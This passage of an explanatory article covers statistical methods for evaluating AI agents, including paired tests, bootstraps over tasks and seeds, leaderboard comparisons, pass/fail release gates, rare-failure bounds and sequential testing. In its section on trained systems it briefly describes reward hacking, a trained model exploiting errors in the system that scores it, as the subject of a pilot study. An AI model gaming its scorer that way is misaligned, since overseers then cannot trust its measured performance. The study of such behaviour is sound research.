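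| Pairs with a non-zero difference | Combinations of signs | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 0.0001 |

With fewer than six such pairs, the test cannot reach the usual 5% level, however large the differences are. The ten-task study therefore could not have found a significant difference with this test, and its p-value of 0.125 reflects a lack of evidence. If the same pattern continued over 20 tasks, with eight differences all in B's favour, the p-value would be 0.008.

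Jarmak's comparison of two configurations on five tasks had the same weakness. After three runs of each configuration, the mean difference was 0.0035, with a paired t interval of −0.0005 to 0.0074. One of the five task differences was exactly zero, so at most four were nonzero, and a sign-flip test could not have given a p-value below 0.125.

When each agent attempts each pass/fail task only once, the sign-flip test becomes the exact McNemar test. It ignores tasks that both agents pass or both fail, and compares how the rest split between the agents with what fair coin tosses would produce. If B alone passes eight tasks and A alone passes two, the p-value is 0.11, whether the benchmark has 20 tasks or 500. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) applies this test to automated judges, to check whether a judge accepts wrong answers from one version of an agent more often than from another.

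A p-value computed from a bootstrap is sometimes zero. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) marks such values with an asterisk and explains that none of the 5,000 resamples fell on the other side of zero, which does not make the probability zero. The paper's main intervals are 90% intervals, about 16% narrower than 95% intervals from the same data, so comparing them with another paper's intervals requires checking that the levels match.

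### Resampling groups of related tasks

The procedure assumes that tasks are independent, which is often untrue. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 tasks generated from 47 templates. Tasks from one template share the same trap, so an agent that falls for it once is likely to fall for it again. The study therefore resamples whole templates, keeping each one's tasks together, and uses the same resample for every model. The resulting difference between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 is 16.4 points, with an interval of 8.9 to 24.8.

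The study ran each model once per task at temperature 0. Its intervals include most of the variation between runs, although the study describes them as leaving it out. Chance variation within a run affects each task's score, so it adds to the spread between tasks that the bootstrap measures. The intervals miss only what affects a whole run at once, such as a slow server.

Grouping related tasks doesn't always change the standard errors much. The 84 core tasks of *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, use only 11 game files, and tasks in the same file share scripts and scenery. But agents' scores within a file were no more alike than scores from different files, and standard errors based on files were on average only 6% larger than those based on tasks.

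A benchmark can easily have too few groups for a reliable bootstrap. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and one project supplies 46% of them. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) therefore bases its main intervals on tasks and resamples projects only as a sensitivity check. This is sensible because, with one project that large, the benchmark has the equivalent of at most about four equal groups, and a bootstrap over four groups is as unreliable as one over four runs. For the same reason, this benchmark alone cannot support a precise claim about software projects in general.

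With few groups, a sign-flip test over whole groups is safer than a bootstrap. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software environments, has 14 families of related tasks. Its test flips the signs of the score differences for all tasks in a family together and tries all 16,384 combinations. Comparing Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave a p-value of 0.0015, since only 24 combinations were at least as extreme as the real result. Comparing Gemini 3.6 Flash with Claude Sonnet 5 gave a p-value of 0.59.

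Repeated runs and variants of a task can be averaged into one score per task before resampling. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualTrialHarness*, tested an agent that turns the plan of a clinical study into database queries. They wrote 24 basic tasks, set each in three complex databases, and ran every combination twice, for 144 attempts per configuration. The full system succeeded in 137 attempts, while a version that looked up the same instructions by keyword search succeeded in 87. They averaged the six attempts at each basic task and resampled the 24 tasks, which gave a difference of 34.7 points with a 97.5% interval of 25.0 to 43.8. They used the 97.5% level because the study made two main comparisons.

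Treating all 144 attempts as independent and unpaired would have given almost the same interval, 24.7 to 44.7, but only because two errors happen to cancel here. Ignoring the pairing widens the interval, and counting related attempts as independent narrows it. On another data set, either error could outweigh the other and leave the interval too wide or too narrow.

The choice of unit can change the estimate as well as the interval. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) measures how much a method for deciding when to intervene in an agent's work reduces regret, the shortfall from the best possible decisions. Averaged over 26 runs, the reduction was 0.396, with an interval of 0.310 to 0.488. Resampling 84 tasks instead gave an estimate of 0.358 and an interval of 0.315 to 0.404. The estimates differ because some runs contributed many more data points than others, and the shorter runs showed larger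 reductions. A team should decide before the study whether to weight runs, tasks or data points equally.

### Resampling runs within tasks

For a claim about these tasks only, the tasks should stay fixed. On each task, the program then draws four runs with replacement from A's four, does the same for B, and averages the differences over all ten tasks. This gives an interval of about −5 to 25 points, which is too narrow because resampling only four runs understates their variance by a quarter. Correcting for this raises the standard error to 9.1 points and widens the interval to about −8 to 28.

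This also shows that the paired intervals in the example are too narrow. A claim about tasks in general is subject to run-to-run noise and to the choice of tasks, so its true standard error cannot be smaller than the one for fixed tasks, but the paired estimate was smaller, at only 4.1 points. The invented differences vary less across tasks than four runs of each task would normally produce, and the paired methods calculate the standard error from that variation.

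Real data can look this regular by luck, especially with few tasks. A team can check for this by computing both standard errors. If the one based on differences between tasks is clearly smaller, the team should not rely on it.

For the wider claim, drawing tasks and then runs within them counts the run-to-run noise twice, just as it does for a single agent.

### Why resampling tasks cannot replace trained systems

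A comparison of training methods involves a source of variation that no task contains. Suppose a team trains *S* pairs of systems, one by each method, and tests all of them on *n* tasks. The variance of the average difference is

σ²ₛ/*S* + σ²ₜ/*n* + σ²ₑ/(*S* × *n*),

where σ²ₛ is the variance of the true difference between pairs of trained systems, σ²ₜ the variance between tasks, and σ²ₑ the remaining noise. Resampling tasks estimates the last two terms. The first depends only on the number of trainings, so it stays the same if the team tests on a million tasks, and a bootstrap over tasks cannot detect it.

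*Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares two trained planning systems with a paired bootstrap over test examples. In one comparison, it finds an accuracy gain of 34.9 points, with an interval of 31.2 to 38.7. The paper notes that its intervals describe uncertainty over examples for fixed trained models and leave out variation across training runs. A gain that large would probably survive retraining, but the interval doesn't show whether it would.

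*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports a pilot with smaller differences. Reward hacking is the tendency of a trained model to exploit errors in the system that scores it. The pilot tested a way of choosing training prompts when several judge models do the scoring. In one arm, a small language model was trained on the prompts the judges disagreed about most, and in the other, on a random selection of the same size. Both arms were trained with three seeds and scored on the same 120 prompts by a judge not used in training.

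The disagreement arm scored higher with all three seeds, by an average of 0.023, but the two-sided sign-flip p-value was 0.25, the smallest possible with three pairs.

With 120 prompts and three seeds, the pilot had 360 differences between responses. The paper reports a pooled analysis that resamples these differences, with a p-value of 0.41, but treats it as secondary because prompts answered by the same trained model are not independent tests of the training method. Testing the six models on 12,000 prompts would show very precisely how these three pairs differ, but a fourth pair could still show a difference of −0.02.

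*Graph-to-Grid (G2G)* (Günay and Gun, 2026) compares models that predict where a football pass will end, with most comparisons using eight test matches and three seeds. Each of 10,000 resamples drew eight matches and three seeds with replacement, then compared the two methods on them. This is the right design when every trained system is tested on every task, because the interval then reflects variation across both tasks and seeds.

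A paired bootstrap doesn't make up for having few seeds, because a bootstrap over three seeds is as unreliable for a difference as for a single mean. For one component of Günay and Gun's model, the interval excluded zero even though the difference varied between seeds by about as much as its average size. They also distrust bootstrap p-values from eight matches, because bootstraps with few groups produce false positives too often. They rely instead on a sign-flip test over matches, but they average the seeds first, so its p-values apply only to the seeds they drew.

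*GoAnt* used five seeds per method and resampled only the seeds, keeping the many trading signals from each search together. The seed is the correct unit to resample, though five are few for a bootstrap.

Pairing two training runs by seed number helps only if something they share, such as the starting weights or the order of the data, makes their results rise and fall together. Otherwise pairing wastes information. With three seeds per method, the paired t interval multiplies the standard error by 4.3 and the unpaired one by 2.8, so pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired results is above about 0.6. Pairing also raises the smallest two-sided p-value an exact test can give. Six unpaired results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the minimum is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for three pairs. With five seeds per method, it is 0.008 unpaired and 0.0625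 paired. The team has to choose between the two tests before it sees the results.

### Every pair on a leaderboard

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and its leaderboard requires at least five attempts at each. One analysis of the public data covered 26 agents and 52,104 attempts, and compared all 325 pairs of agents with a bootstrap that resampled whole tasks. The bootstrap could not separate 23% of the pairs, or about 75. It could separate only one of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%.

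Treating all the attempts as independent would have made the confidence intervals about half as wide. This is consistent with the intraclass correlations, which were between 0.5 and 0.8. With five attempts per task, correlations in that range make the correct standard error of an agent's score 1.7 to 2.0 times as large as the naive one, which assumes independence. On a leaderboard with naive intervals, many rankings would look settled when the data are insufficient to determine them.

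Testing 325 pairs also produces false differences by chance. If all 26 agents were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still find about 16 differences. The analysis used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the reported differences below 5%. Other studies use the Holm correction, which is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false finding. *Task Success Is Not Enough* applies it across all 55 pairs of its 11 models.

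When many agents share the same tasks, the program should use the same bootstrap draws for all of them, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* does, so that the comparisons are consistent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits a single regression model to all the agents' scores. With only two agents, this model reduces to Miller's paired formula.

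The Terminal-Bench analysis overstated its result by calling the unseparated pairs statistically equivalent. A test can fail to separate two agents because they are equally good or because the study is too small to detect the difference. In *OpenGameEval*, which used 84 tasks with 16 attempts at each, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power was 9.2 points for the median pair of models and ranged from 6.2 to 11.7 points across all 78 pairs. A true difference of 5 points, the gap between 5th and 13th place on Terminal-Bench, would be significant in only about a third of studies with that median precision. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same power would take about 790 tasks.

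To show that two agents are equivalent, a team has to set the smallest difference that matters in advance and then find that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. The reward-hacking pilot shows neither equivalence nor an improvement, since its interval runs from a loss of 0.023 to a gain of 0.069. If two agents on Terminal-Bench scored one point apart with a standard error of 3.3 points, the interval would run from about −5.5 to 7.5. A buyer could reasonably choose the cheaper agent, but the result would not show that the two perform equally well.

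Larger differences stand out on the same leaderboard. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22 points higher with one scaffold than with another, and Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied by 15 points across four scaffolds. A team choosing between adjacent entries in the ranking may therefore gain more by trying another scaffold.

A bootstrap over tasks also assumes that each task's score is valid. Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Most of the retested agents improved, and the largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. That gain is larger than the gap between 5th and 13th place, so such repairs can easily change the ranking, and intervals computed from the old tasks did not account for this.

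Terminal-Bench reports that by version 3.0, many tasks had become so easy that agents' scores were bunched in a narrow range. Deleting such tasks spreads the scores out but adds no evidence about which agent is better. In the ten-task example, removing the six tasks with no difference would raise B's lead from 10 points to 25 but leave the sign-flip p-value at 0.125. Separating the agents requires new tasks that some of them solve and others don't.

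## Turning an estimate into a pass or fail decision

Even when a confidence interval is correct, teams can disagree about whether to ship the agent. In the opening example, the interval ran from 60.0% to 67.2% and the bar was 63%, so one team could ship the agent and another could reject it. A team can avoid this ambiguity by deciding five things before the first run.

1. Name the decision, including what will happen after each possible result.
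2. Set the bar, or name the agent that the new one has to beat.
3. Estimate the cost of each error: shipping an agent that should have failed, and holding back one that should have passed.
4. Choose the smallest difference that matters.
5. Write down the rule, the number of tasks and runs, and the treatment of runs that end without a score.

Jarmak advises recording the pass/fail rule before any run starts, because otherwise a team can accept a regression in a release it favours and reject the same regression in another. She also treats infrastructure errors as a separate outcome. They block a release until the team repeats the affected attempts, but they don't count for or against the agent.

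### Passing a fixed bar

The simplest rule with a known error rate passes an agent only if its whole confidence interval lies above the bar. Only the lower end can stop an agent from passing, so the team can use a one-sided 95% limit. When it knows the run-to-run standard deviation σ well, that limit is

mean − 1.645 × σ/√*N*

for *N* runs. An agent whose true score is exactly at the bar then passes 5% of the time, and a worse one passes less often. Requiring the ordinary two-sided 95% interval to clear the bar is a stricter version of the rule, with an error rate of 2.5%.

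Suppose σ is 1.5 points and the team wants an agent that is truly 1 point above the bar to pass 80% of the time. The observed mean has to be 1.645 standard errors above the bar, and the true score has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that. If Δ is the distance between the true score and the bar, the number of runs is

*N* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² = 6.18 × 1.5²/1² ≈ 14.

If the team has to estimate σ from the same runs, the larger *t* multiplier raises the number of runs needed to 16. With only three runs, the rule would pass this agent 20% of the time, and an agent would have to be 3.4 points above the bar to have an 80% chance of passing.

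A rule with two outcomes gives the same verdict to an agent that narrowly misses passing and one that scores far below the bar. A three-way rule separates them by passing an agent if its confidence interval is entirely above the bar, failing it if the interval is entirely below, and otherwise leaving it undecided. The table gives the chance of each verdict with 14 runs and a known σ of 1.5 points.

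| True score | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points below the bar | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |
| 1 point below | under 0.1% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 points below | 0.2% | 65% | 35% |
| At the bar | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.5 points above | 35% | 65% | 0.2% |
| 1 point above | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 points above | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The median-of-three gate passed an agent 1 point below the bar 16% of the time. This rule almost never passes such an agent, but it leaves many close cases undecided. In the opening example, the one-sided limits are 61.2% and 66.0%, so the result is undecided. The team can then keep its current agent, release the new one to a few users, or do more runs under a plan that accounts for looking at the data twice.

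### Comparing with the current agent

When the bar is the current agent's measured score, the bar also has sampling error. Suppose a team runs the current agent three times, treats the mean as a fixed bar, and runs a new agent 14 times. If the two agents are equally good, the new one passes 24% of the time instead of 5%, because the rule doesn't account for chance variation in the current agent's three runs.

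The team should instead compute an interval for the difference between the agents and pass the new one if the whole interval is above zero. Both agents now contribute noise, so it takes 28 runs of each to match the precision of 14 runs against a fixed bar. With 28 runs of each, the new agent's chances of passing are the same as in the table: 5% if it is no better than the current agent, 35% if it is half a point better and 80% if it is a full point better.

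A cheaper agent may be worth adopting even if it is no better. A team can decide with a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use for drugs that are easier to take than existing ones. The new agent passes if the whole interval for the difference lies above −*M*, where *M* is the largest loss the team will accept. If the new agent saves $0.50 per task and each additional failure costs $25 of an engineer's time, *M* is 2 percentage points, because a larger loss would cost more than the agent saves.

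With that margin, seven runs of each agent are enough when σ is known, or eight with the *t* correction. An equally good agent then passes 80% of the time, one 1 point worse passes 35%, and one 2 points worse passes 5%. The team has to choose *M* before it sees the data, because any agent passes if the margin is wide enough.

A broken evaluation makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because a harness that wrongly fails both agents on half the tasks halves the gap between them. The team can check for this by including an agent it knows is worse and confirming that the study detects the difference.

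Small losses can also accumulate. If five releases in a row each score 1 point lower than the one before, the last is 5 points worse than the original, even though each comparison stayed within the margin. The team can detect this decline by also comparing every candidate with one fixed older release. That release has to remain runnable, because Jarmak warns that with a score copied from an old report, the team can't tell whether the agent or the evaluation changed. If the old release now fails too, she would block the new one until the team understands why.

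### Who bears the burden of proof

These rules place the burden of proof on the new agent, since a small or noisy study will seldom pass it. The opposite rule fails an agent only if its whole interval lies below the bar, which puts the burden on whoever wants to stop the release. With three runs and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an agent whose true score is 1 point below the bar would still pass 80% of the time. This rule gives a team that wants to ship a reason to run the smallest study it can.

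The costs of the two errors determine where the burden belongs. Let *S* be the cost of shipping an agent that is below the bar and *H* the cost of holding back one that is above it. Shipping has the lower expected cost when the probability that the agent is below the bar is less than

*H* / (*H* + *S*).

A 5% limit therefore suits a decision in which wrongly shipping is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding back. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%, and shipping is the better choice whenever the agent is more likely than not to be above the bar.

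In the opening example, a one-sided *t*-test against the 63% bar gives a p-value of 0.27. If the team has no earlier evidence about the agent, this is also roughly the probability that the true score is below the bar. Shipping was reasonable if a mistaken release would do less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a mistaken delay. That might well be true of an agent that drafts internal summaries. But if the agent moves customers' money, a bad release could do hundreds of times as much harm as a delay, and three runs could not justify shipping.

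When a gate is meant to prevent harm, an undecided result should not count as safe. Otherwise, an agent is most likely to be released after the least informative study. Treating undecided results as unsafe means that some harmless agents will wait for more tests or run under restrictions they don't need. The team should account for these delays and unneeded restrictions in *H*.

### A bar inside the interval

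In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate that shows how wide the undecided region can be. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

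METR sets no security threshold, but suppose a company had promised stricter security for any model with a horizon above 24 hours. A gate based only on the 16-hour estimate would let the model through without the extra security, even though the interval extends past 48 hours. The evidence doesn't show whether the model's horizon is above or below 24 hours. Since the rule exists to prevent harm, the company should apply the stricter security until it has better evidence. If the threshold were 8 hours, the stricter security would clearly apply, because the whole interval lies above it.

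*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A gate at 14 hours that used only the estimates would treat this model differently from one with an estimate above 14 hours, even if 14 hours were well inside both intervals. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally capable. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits that error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller because the models' results are correlated. But the note also says that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

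More runs would have done little to narrow these intervals. METR runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but only five of its 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or longer. To find an upper limit on what a model can do, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Cotra adds that the human times for many of the long tasks were guessed rather than measured.

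An undecided verdict of this kind calls for new tasks. METR added much longer ones in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer measurements that month. The May interval comes from the older task set.

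### Ruling out rare failures

Some gates concern a failure that should almost never happen, such as deleting a customer's data. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
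|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Three runs without a failure are compatible with an agent that fails more often than it succeeds. If none of *n* runs fails and *n* is above about 30, 3/*n* is a good approximation to the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

A good agent can also fail such a gate. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it completes 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and even at 0.1%, only 74% of the time. The team can make the gate more forgiving by requiring 473 runs and allowing one failure, which also supports a limit of 1%. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes that version 92% of the time. The team has to choose between the two versions beforehand. If it starts with 299 runs and extends the study only after seeing a failure, the chance of passing an agent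 with a true failure rate of 1% rises above 5%.

The runs must also be independent in the sense that the team's claim requires. Repeating ten tasks 30 times each supports a limit for those ten tasks but says little about other tasks. METR's note estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths, and that far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to have faulty scoring. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would appear to succeed only 98% of the time, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. The note also says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so these requirements matter for ordinary decisions about delegation as well as for safety gates.

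A confidence limit can also bound the wrong side of an estimate for a safety claim. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) tested how agents choose software tools from a registry that outsiders can add to. In each of 1,000 trials, a generator added misleading tools over ten rounds, adapting them to the agent's previous choice. One bad choice in any round failed the whole trial. This rule is sensible when a single wrong call can expose data, but it is strict. An agent that chooses well 99% of the time would pass all ten rounds in only about 90% of trials, if the rounds were independent.

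In the two hardest tests, the upper limit on the agents' success rate was about 20%, which is strong evidence that they were unreliable under those conditions. But an upper limit cannot show that an agent is safe, because even an agent that succeeded in all 1,000 trials would have an upper limit of 100%. A safety claim must be based on the lower limit, which would be 99.7% for that agent, and the claim would cover only tools drawn in the same way.

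Another kind of gate requires every run to succeed. Jarmak suggests this for agents that have to work without supervision. The team replays a small set of its own past tasks *k* times each and blocks the release if any attempt fails. She would choose *k* based on how serious one failure would be in production, how much results vary in a pilot, and the budget. Her sources support repeated trials, but she notes that they do not test whether this gate predicts reliability in production.

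A gate that requires every run to pass is hard to tune. With 20 tasks and five runs of each, a scorer that wrongly fails 1% of good attempts would block a perfect agent 63% of the time. To keep that below 5%, the scorer could wrongly fail no more than about one good attempt in 2,000. Yet an agent that fails one of the tasks a fifth of the time would still pass all five runs of that task 33% of the time. Allowing up to three failures among the 100 attempts would let the perfect agent pass 98% of the time, but the gate could also pass an agent that failed three of its five runs on one task.

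### The best of many variants

A team often tests several variants of an agent and sends only the highest scorer to the gate. That score is too high on average, because the team picks it partly for its luck. The highest of six independent values from a normal distribution lies 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on average, and a median of three runs has a standard deviation of 0.67σ. The best of six identical agents, judged by medians of three, therefore looks better than it is by

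1.27 × 0.67σ = 0.85σ.

If σ is 1.5 points, the exaggeration is 1.3 points with six identical agents, 1.9 with 20 and 2.3 with 50. Using the mean of three runs lowers the figure for six agents only to 1.1 points.

Selecting from several variants also weakens the gate. If six variants are all 1 point below the bar, a median-of-three gate passes at least one of them 65% of the time. The one-sided 5% rule is better but still too lenient, because it passes at least one of six agents that are exactly at the bar 26% of the time.

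One remedy is to divide the 5% error rate among the six variants. To keep an 80% chance of passing a variant that is 1 point above the bar, the team then needs 24 runs of each, or 144 in all. The team can instead use three runs of each to choose a winner and then give the winner 14 fresh runs, for a total of 32. The luck that helped the variant win doesn't affect the fresh runs, so the ordinary 5% rule applies to them, as long as the team leaves the first three runs out of the final mean.

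The saving makes the team more likely to miss a real improvement. If one variant is truly 1 point better than the other five, the three-run screen picks it only about half the time. Fresh runs also correct only for chance variation between runs. If the team tuned the variants on the same tasks, the winner may suit those tasks unusually well, so a claim about other tasks needs fresh tasks too.

### When the higher mean is enough

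All of these safeguards protect against adopting an agent that is no better, but in many everyday choices that error does no harm. Suppose a team has written two new prompts, must use one of them and can switch freely between them. It has run both equally often and has no earlier reason to prefer either. If the two errors would be equally harmful, the team should use the prompt with the higher mean, however few runs it has made. A significance test wouldn't change the choice, because the team would still have to pick a prompt after an inconclusive result, and the one that scored higher is more likely to be better.

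The expected loss from choosing this way is small. It equals the true gap multiplied by the probability of picking the worse prompt. With a larger gap, a mistake loses more points but is less likely. The expected loss is greatest when the gap is about 0.75 standard errors of the difference, where it reaches 0.17 standard errors. With three runs of each prompt and a σ of 1.5 points, the team loses at most 0.21 points on average.

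Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and each additional success saves $25. The largest expected loss is then about $520 a month. Running each prompt 12 times instead of three would halve that loss, but would take 9,000 more attempts on a set of 500 tasks. At $0.50 each, the extra attempts would cost $4,500 and take at least 17 months to pay for themselves. Many teams revise their prompts sooner than that, so more runs would waste money. If the agent handled a thousand times as many tasks, the extra attempts would pay for themselves within a day.

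Statisticians have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s as "ranking and selection", and clinical researchers later applied it to trials. Simon, Wittes and Ellenberg (1985), in *Randomized phase II clinical trials*, proposed choosing the experimental treatment with the best observed response rate, however small its lead. They sized the trial so that a treatment 15 percentage points better than the others would be chosen 90% of the time. With response rates of 20% and 35%, this takes about 29 patients per treatment, compared with about 135 for an ordinary two-sided test with 80% power.

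For two agents with a true difference Δ, the same 90% target requires

*N* = 3.3 σ²/Δ²

runs of each, about a fifth of the usual 16σ²/Δ². With σ at 1.5 points and a 2-point difference, two runs of each agent are enough, and three runs pick the better agent 95% of the time. With a 1-point difference, three runs do so 79% of the time. The procedure always names a winner, however, even when all the candidates are equally good or worse than the agent already in use. It can guide a choice among new options, but it gives no grounds for announcing that the winner is better.

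Feit and Berman (2019), in *Test & Roll*, make the size of the test itself a question of profit. A company tries two options on some of its customers and then gives the apparent winner to the rest. A larger test improves the choice, but it also gives more customers the worse option and leaves fewer to benefit from the better one. If *P* is the total number of customers and *r* is the variance of one customer's outcome divided by the variance of true performance among options, the most profitable test gives each option to

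√( *Pr*/4 + (3*r*/4)² ) − 3*r*/4

customers.

Suppose a company has 10,000 support tickets to divide between two agents. Each ticket's outcome has a standard deviation of about 50 points, and agents of this kind typically differ from their average by 2 points, so *r* is 625. The best test gives each agent about 870 tickets. A conventional test for a 2-point difference would need 9,800 tickets per agent, or 19,600 in total, almost twice as many as the company has. The formula applies only if test tickets are real work with the same value as later ones, the company knows how much agents usually differ, and a bad outcome does no harm beyond the ticket itself. It doesn't fit a laboratory benchmark, where the attempts help no customers and the number to buy depends on their price.

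A few runs per candidate is also the right choice for screening a long list. The table shows how a team could spend 60 runs if σ is 1.5 points and the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The last column shows how far the winner's true score is expected to be above the average candidate's.

| Candidates | Runs of each | True lead of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1.29 points |
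| 20 | 3 | 1.41 points |
| 12 | 5 | 1.35 points |
| 6 | 10 | 1.14 points |
| 2 | 30 | 0.54 points |

Running each of 20 candidates three times gives the best result here, because testing more candidates helps more than scoring a few precisely. The winner's three runs would show an average lead of 2.5 points, which overstates its true lead, so the team still needs fresh runs to learn how good it is. The advantage also depends on how much the candidates really differ. If their true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the winner of the 20 would be less than 0.2 points better than average. Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem in agent evolution. In one pool, a single attempt per task was no better than chance at picking the better of two skills.

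Choosing the agent with the higher mean is no longer right when one of the conditions for that rule fails. If switching takes time or money, the new agent needs a lead large enough to justify it. If one error can do serious harm, the probabilities have to meet a stricter limit, set by how harmful each error would be. If other people will build on the result, a wrong claim that one method is better can do far more harm than a wrong choice between two prompts.

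A team's experience with past changes can also be a reason to keep the current agent. Suppose the true effects of those changes on the score had a mean of −1 point and a standard deviation of 1 point. After three runs of each agent, the team should combine that history with the new data. Its best estimate of the new agent's effect is positive only if the new agent leads by more than 1.5 points in those runs.

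## Adding runs in stages

A team that has run each agent three times often adds a few more runs if the result is unclear, then checks again. If it stops as soon as the result looks clear, a lucky streak at any one check can mislead it, even though more data should make the answer more reliable.

The median-of-three gate, for example, passes an agent whose true score is 1 point below the bar 16% of the time. If the team makes three fresh runs after a fail and accepts a pass from either attempt, the agent passes 29% of the time, and a third attempt raises this to 40%.

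### How repeated looks raise the false-positive rate

Significance tests have the same weakness. Suppose two agents are equally good, and a team tests the difference at the 5% level after every batch of runs, using all the runs so far. The table shows how often at least one of the tests finds a difference.

| Looks at the data | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
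| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated false-positive rates for repeated looks at the data in 1969, and the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives their figures for 5, 100 and 1,000 looks. Simulations agree with their results for small numbers of looks. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found a rate above 8% with two looks, and *Sequential methods and trial protocols* found 19% with ten.

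Five independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 23% instead of 14%. The rate rises more slowly with repeated looks because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones. But it keeps rising, and *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out that a team that keeps testing without limit will almost certainly find a difference eventually, even if none exists.

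### Group-sequential designs

In a group-sequential design, the team fixes the number of looks and the maximum number of runs in advance. It applies a stricter threshold at each look to keep the false-positive rate over the whole study at 5%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists the p-value that a result must fall below at each of five equally spaced looks.

| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
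|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |
| Haybittle-Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Pocock's rule offers the best chance of stopping early, but if a study runs to the end, a p-value of 0.03 does not count as significant. The O'Brien-Fleming rule almost never stops a study at the first look, and its last threshold is close to the usual 5%. The Haybittle-Peto rule is the easiest to remember, but its total error rate is approximately, not exactly, 5%.

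Klim McPherson brought the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that he gave a threshold of 1.07% for ten looks and told researchers to write the number and timing of looks into the protocol. Lan and DeMets loosened that requirement in 1983 with alpha spending. The team decides beforehand how much of the 5% it may use by each stage, and a program calculates the threshold from the number of runs completed. This helps when a server problem leaves 12 runs at a look planned for ten, but the results so far must not influence when the team looks.

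Stopping early also exaggerates the winner's lead. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulated trials with up to ten looks and a true difference of 0.35 standard deviations. In the trials that found a significant difference, the observed difference averaged 0.53. A team that stops early can therefore trust the direction of the result more than its size.

### The sequential probability ratio test

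*Sequential Analysis* describes Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which lets evaluators check the results after every run. The test compares two specific hypotheses and stops when the data favour one of them strongly enough.

In an example from sackfield's *Wrangling Evals*, a team wants to pass an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and fail one that succeeds 50% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in each case. A running total starts at zero. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The agent passes when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and fails when it reaches −2.94.

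The team can follow the same rule by counting failures.

| Failures | Passes on reaching run | Fails if the last failure came by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | never |
| 1 | 10 | never |
| 2 | 13 | never |
| 3 | 16 | never |
| 4 | 19 | 5 |
| 5 | 22 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 11 |
| 7 | 27 | 14 |

An agent with two failures passes if it reaches run 13 without a third. An agent fails if its fifth failure comes at run 8 or earlier.

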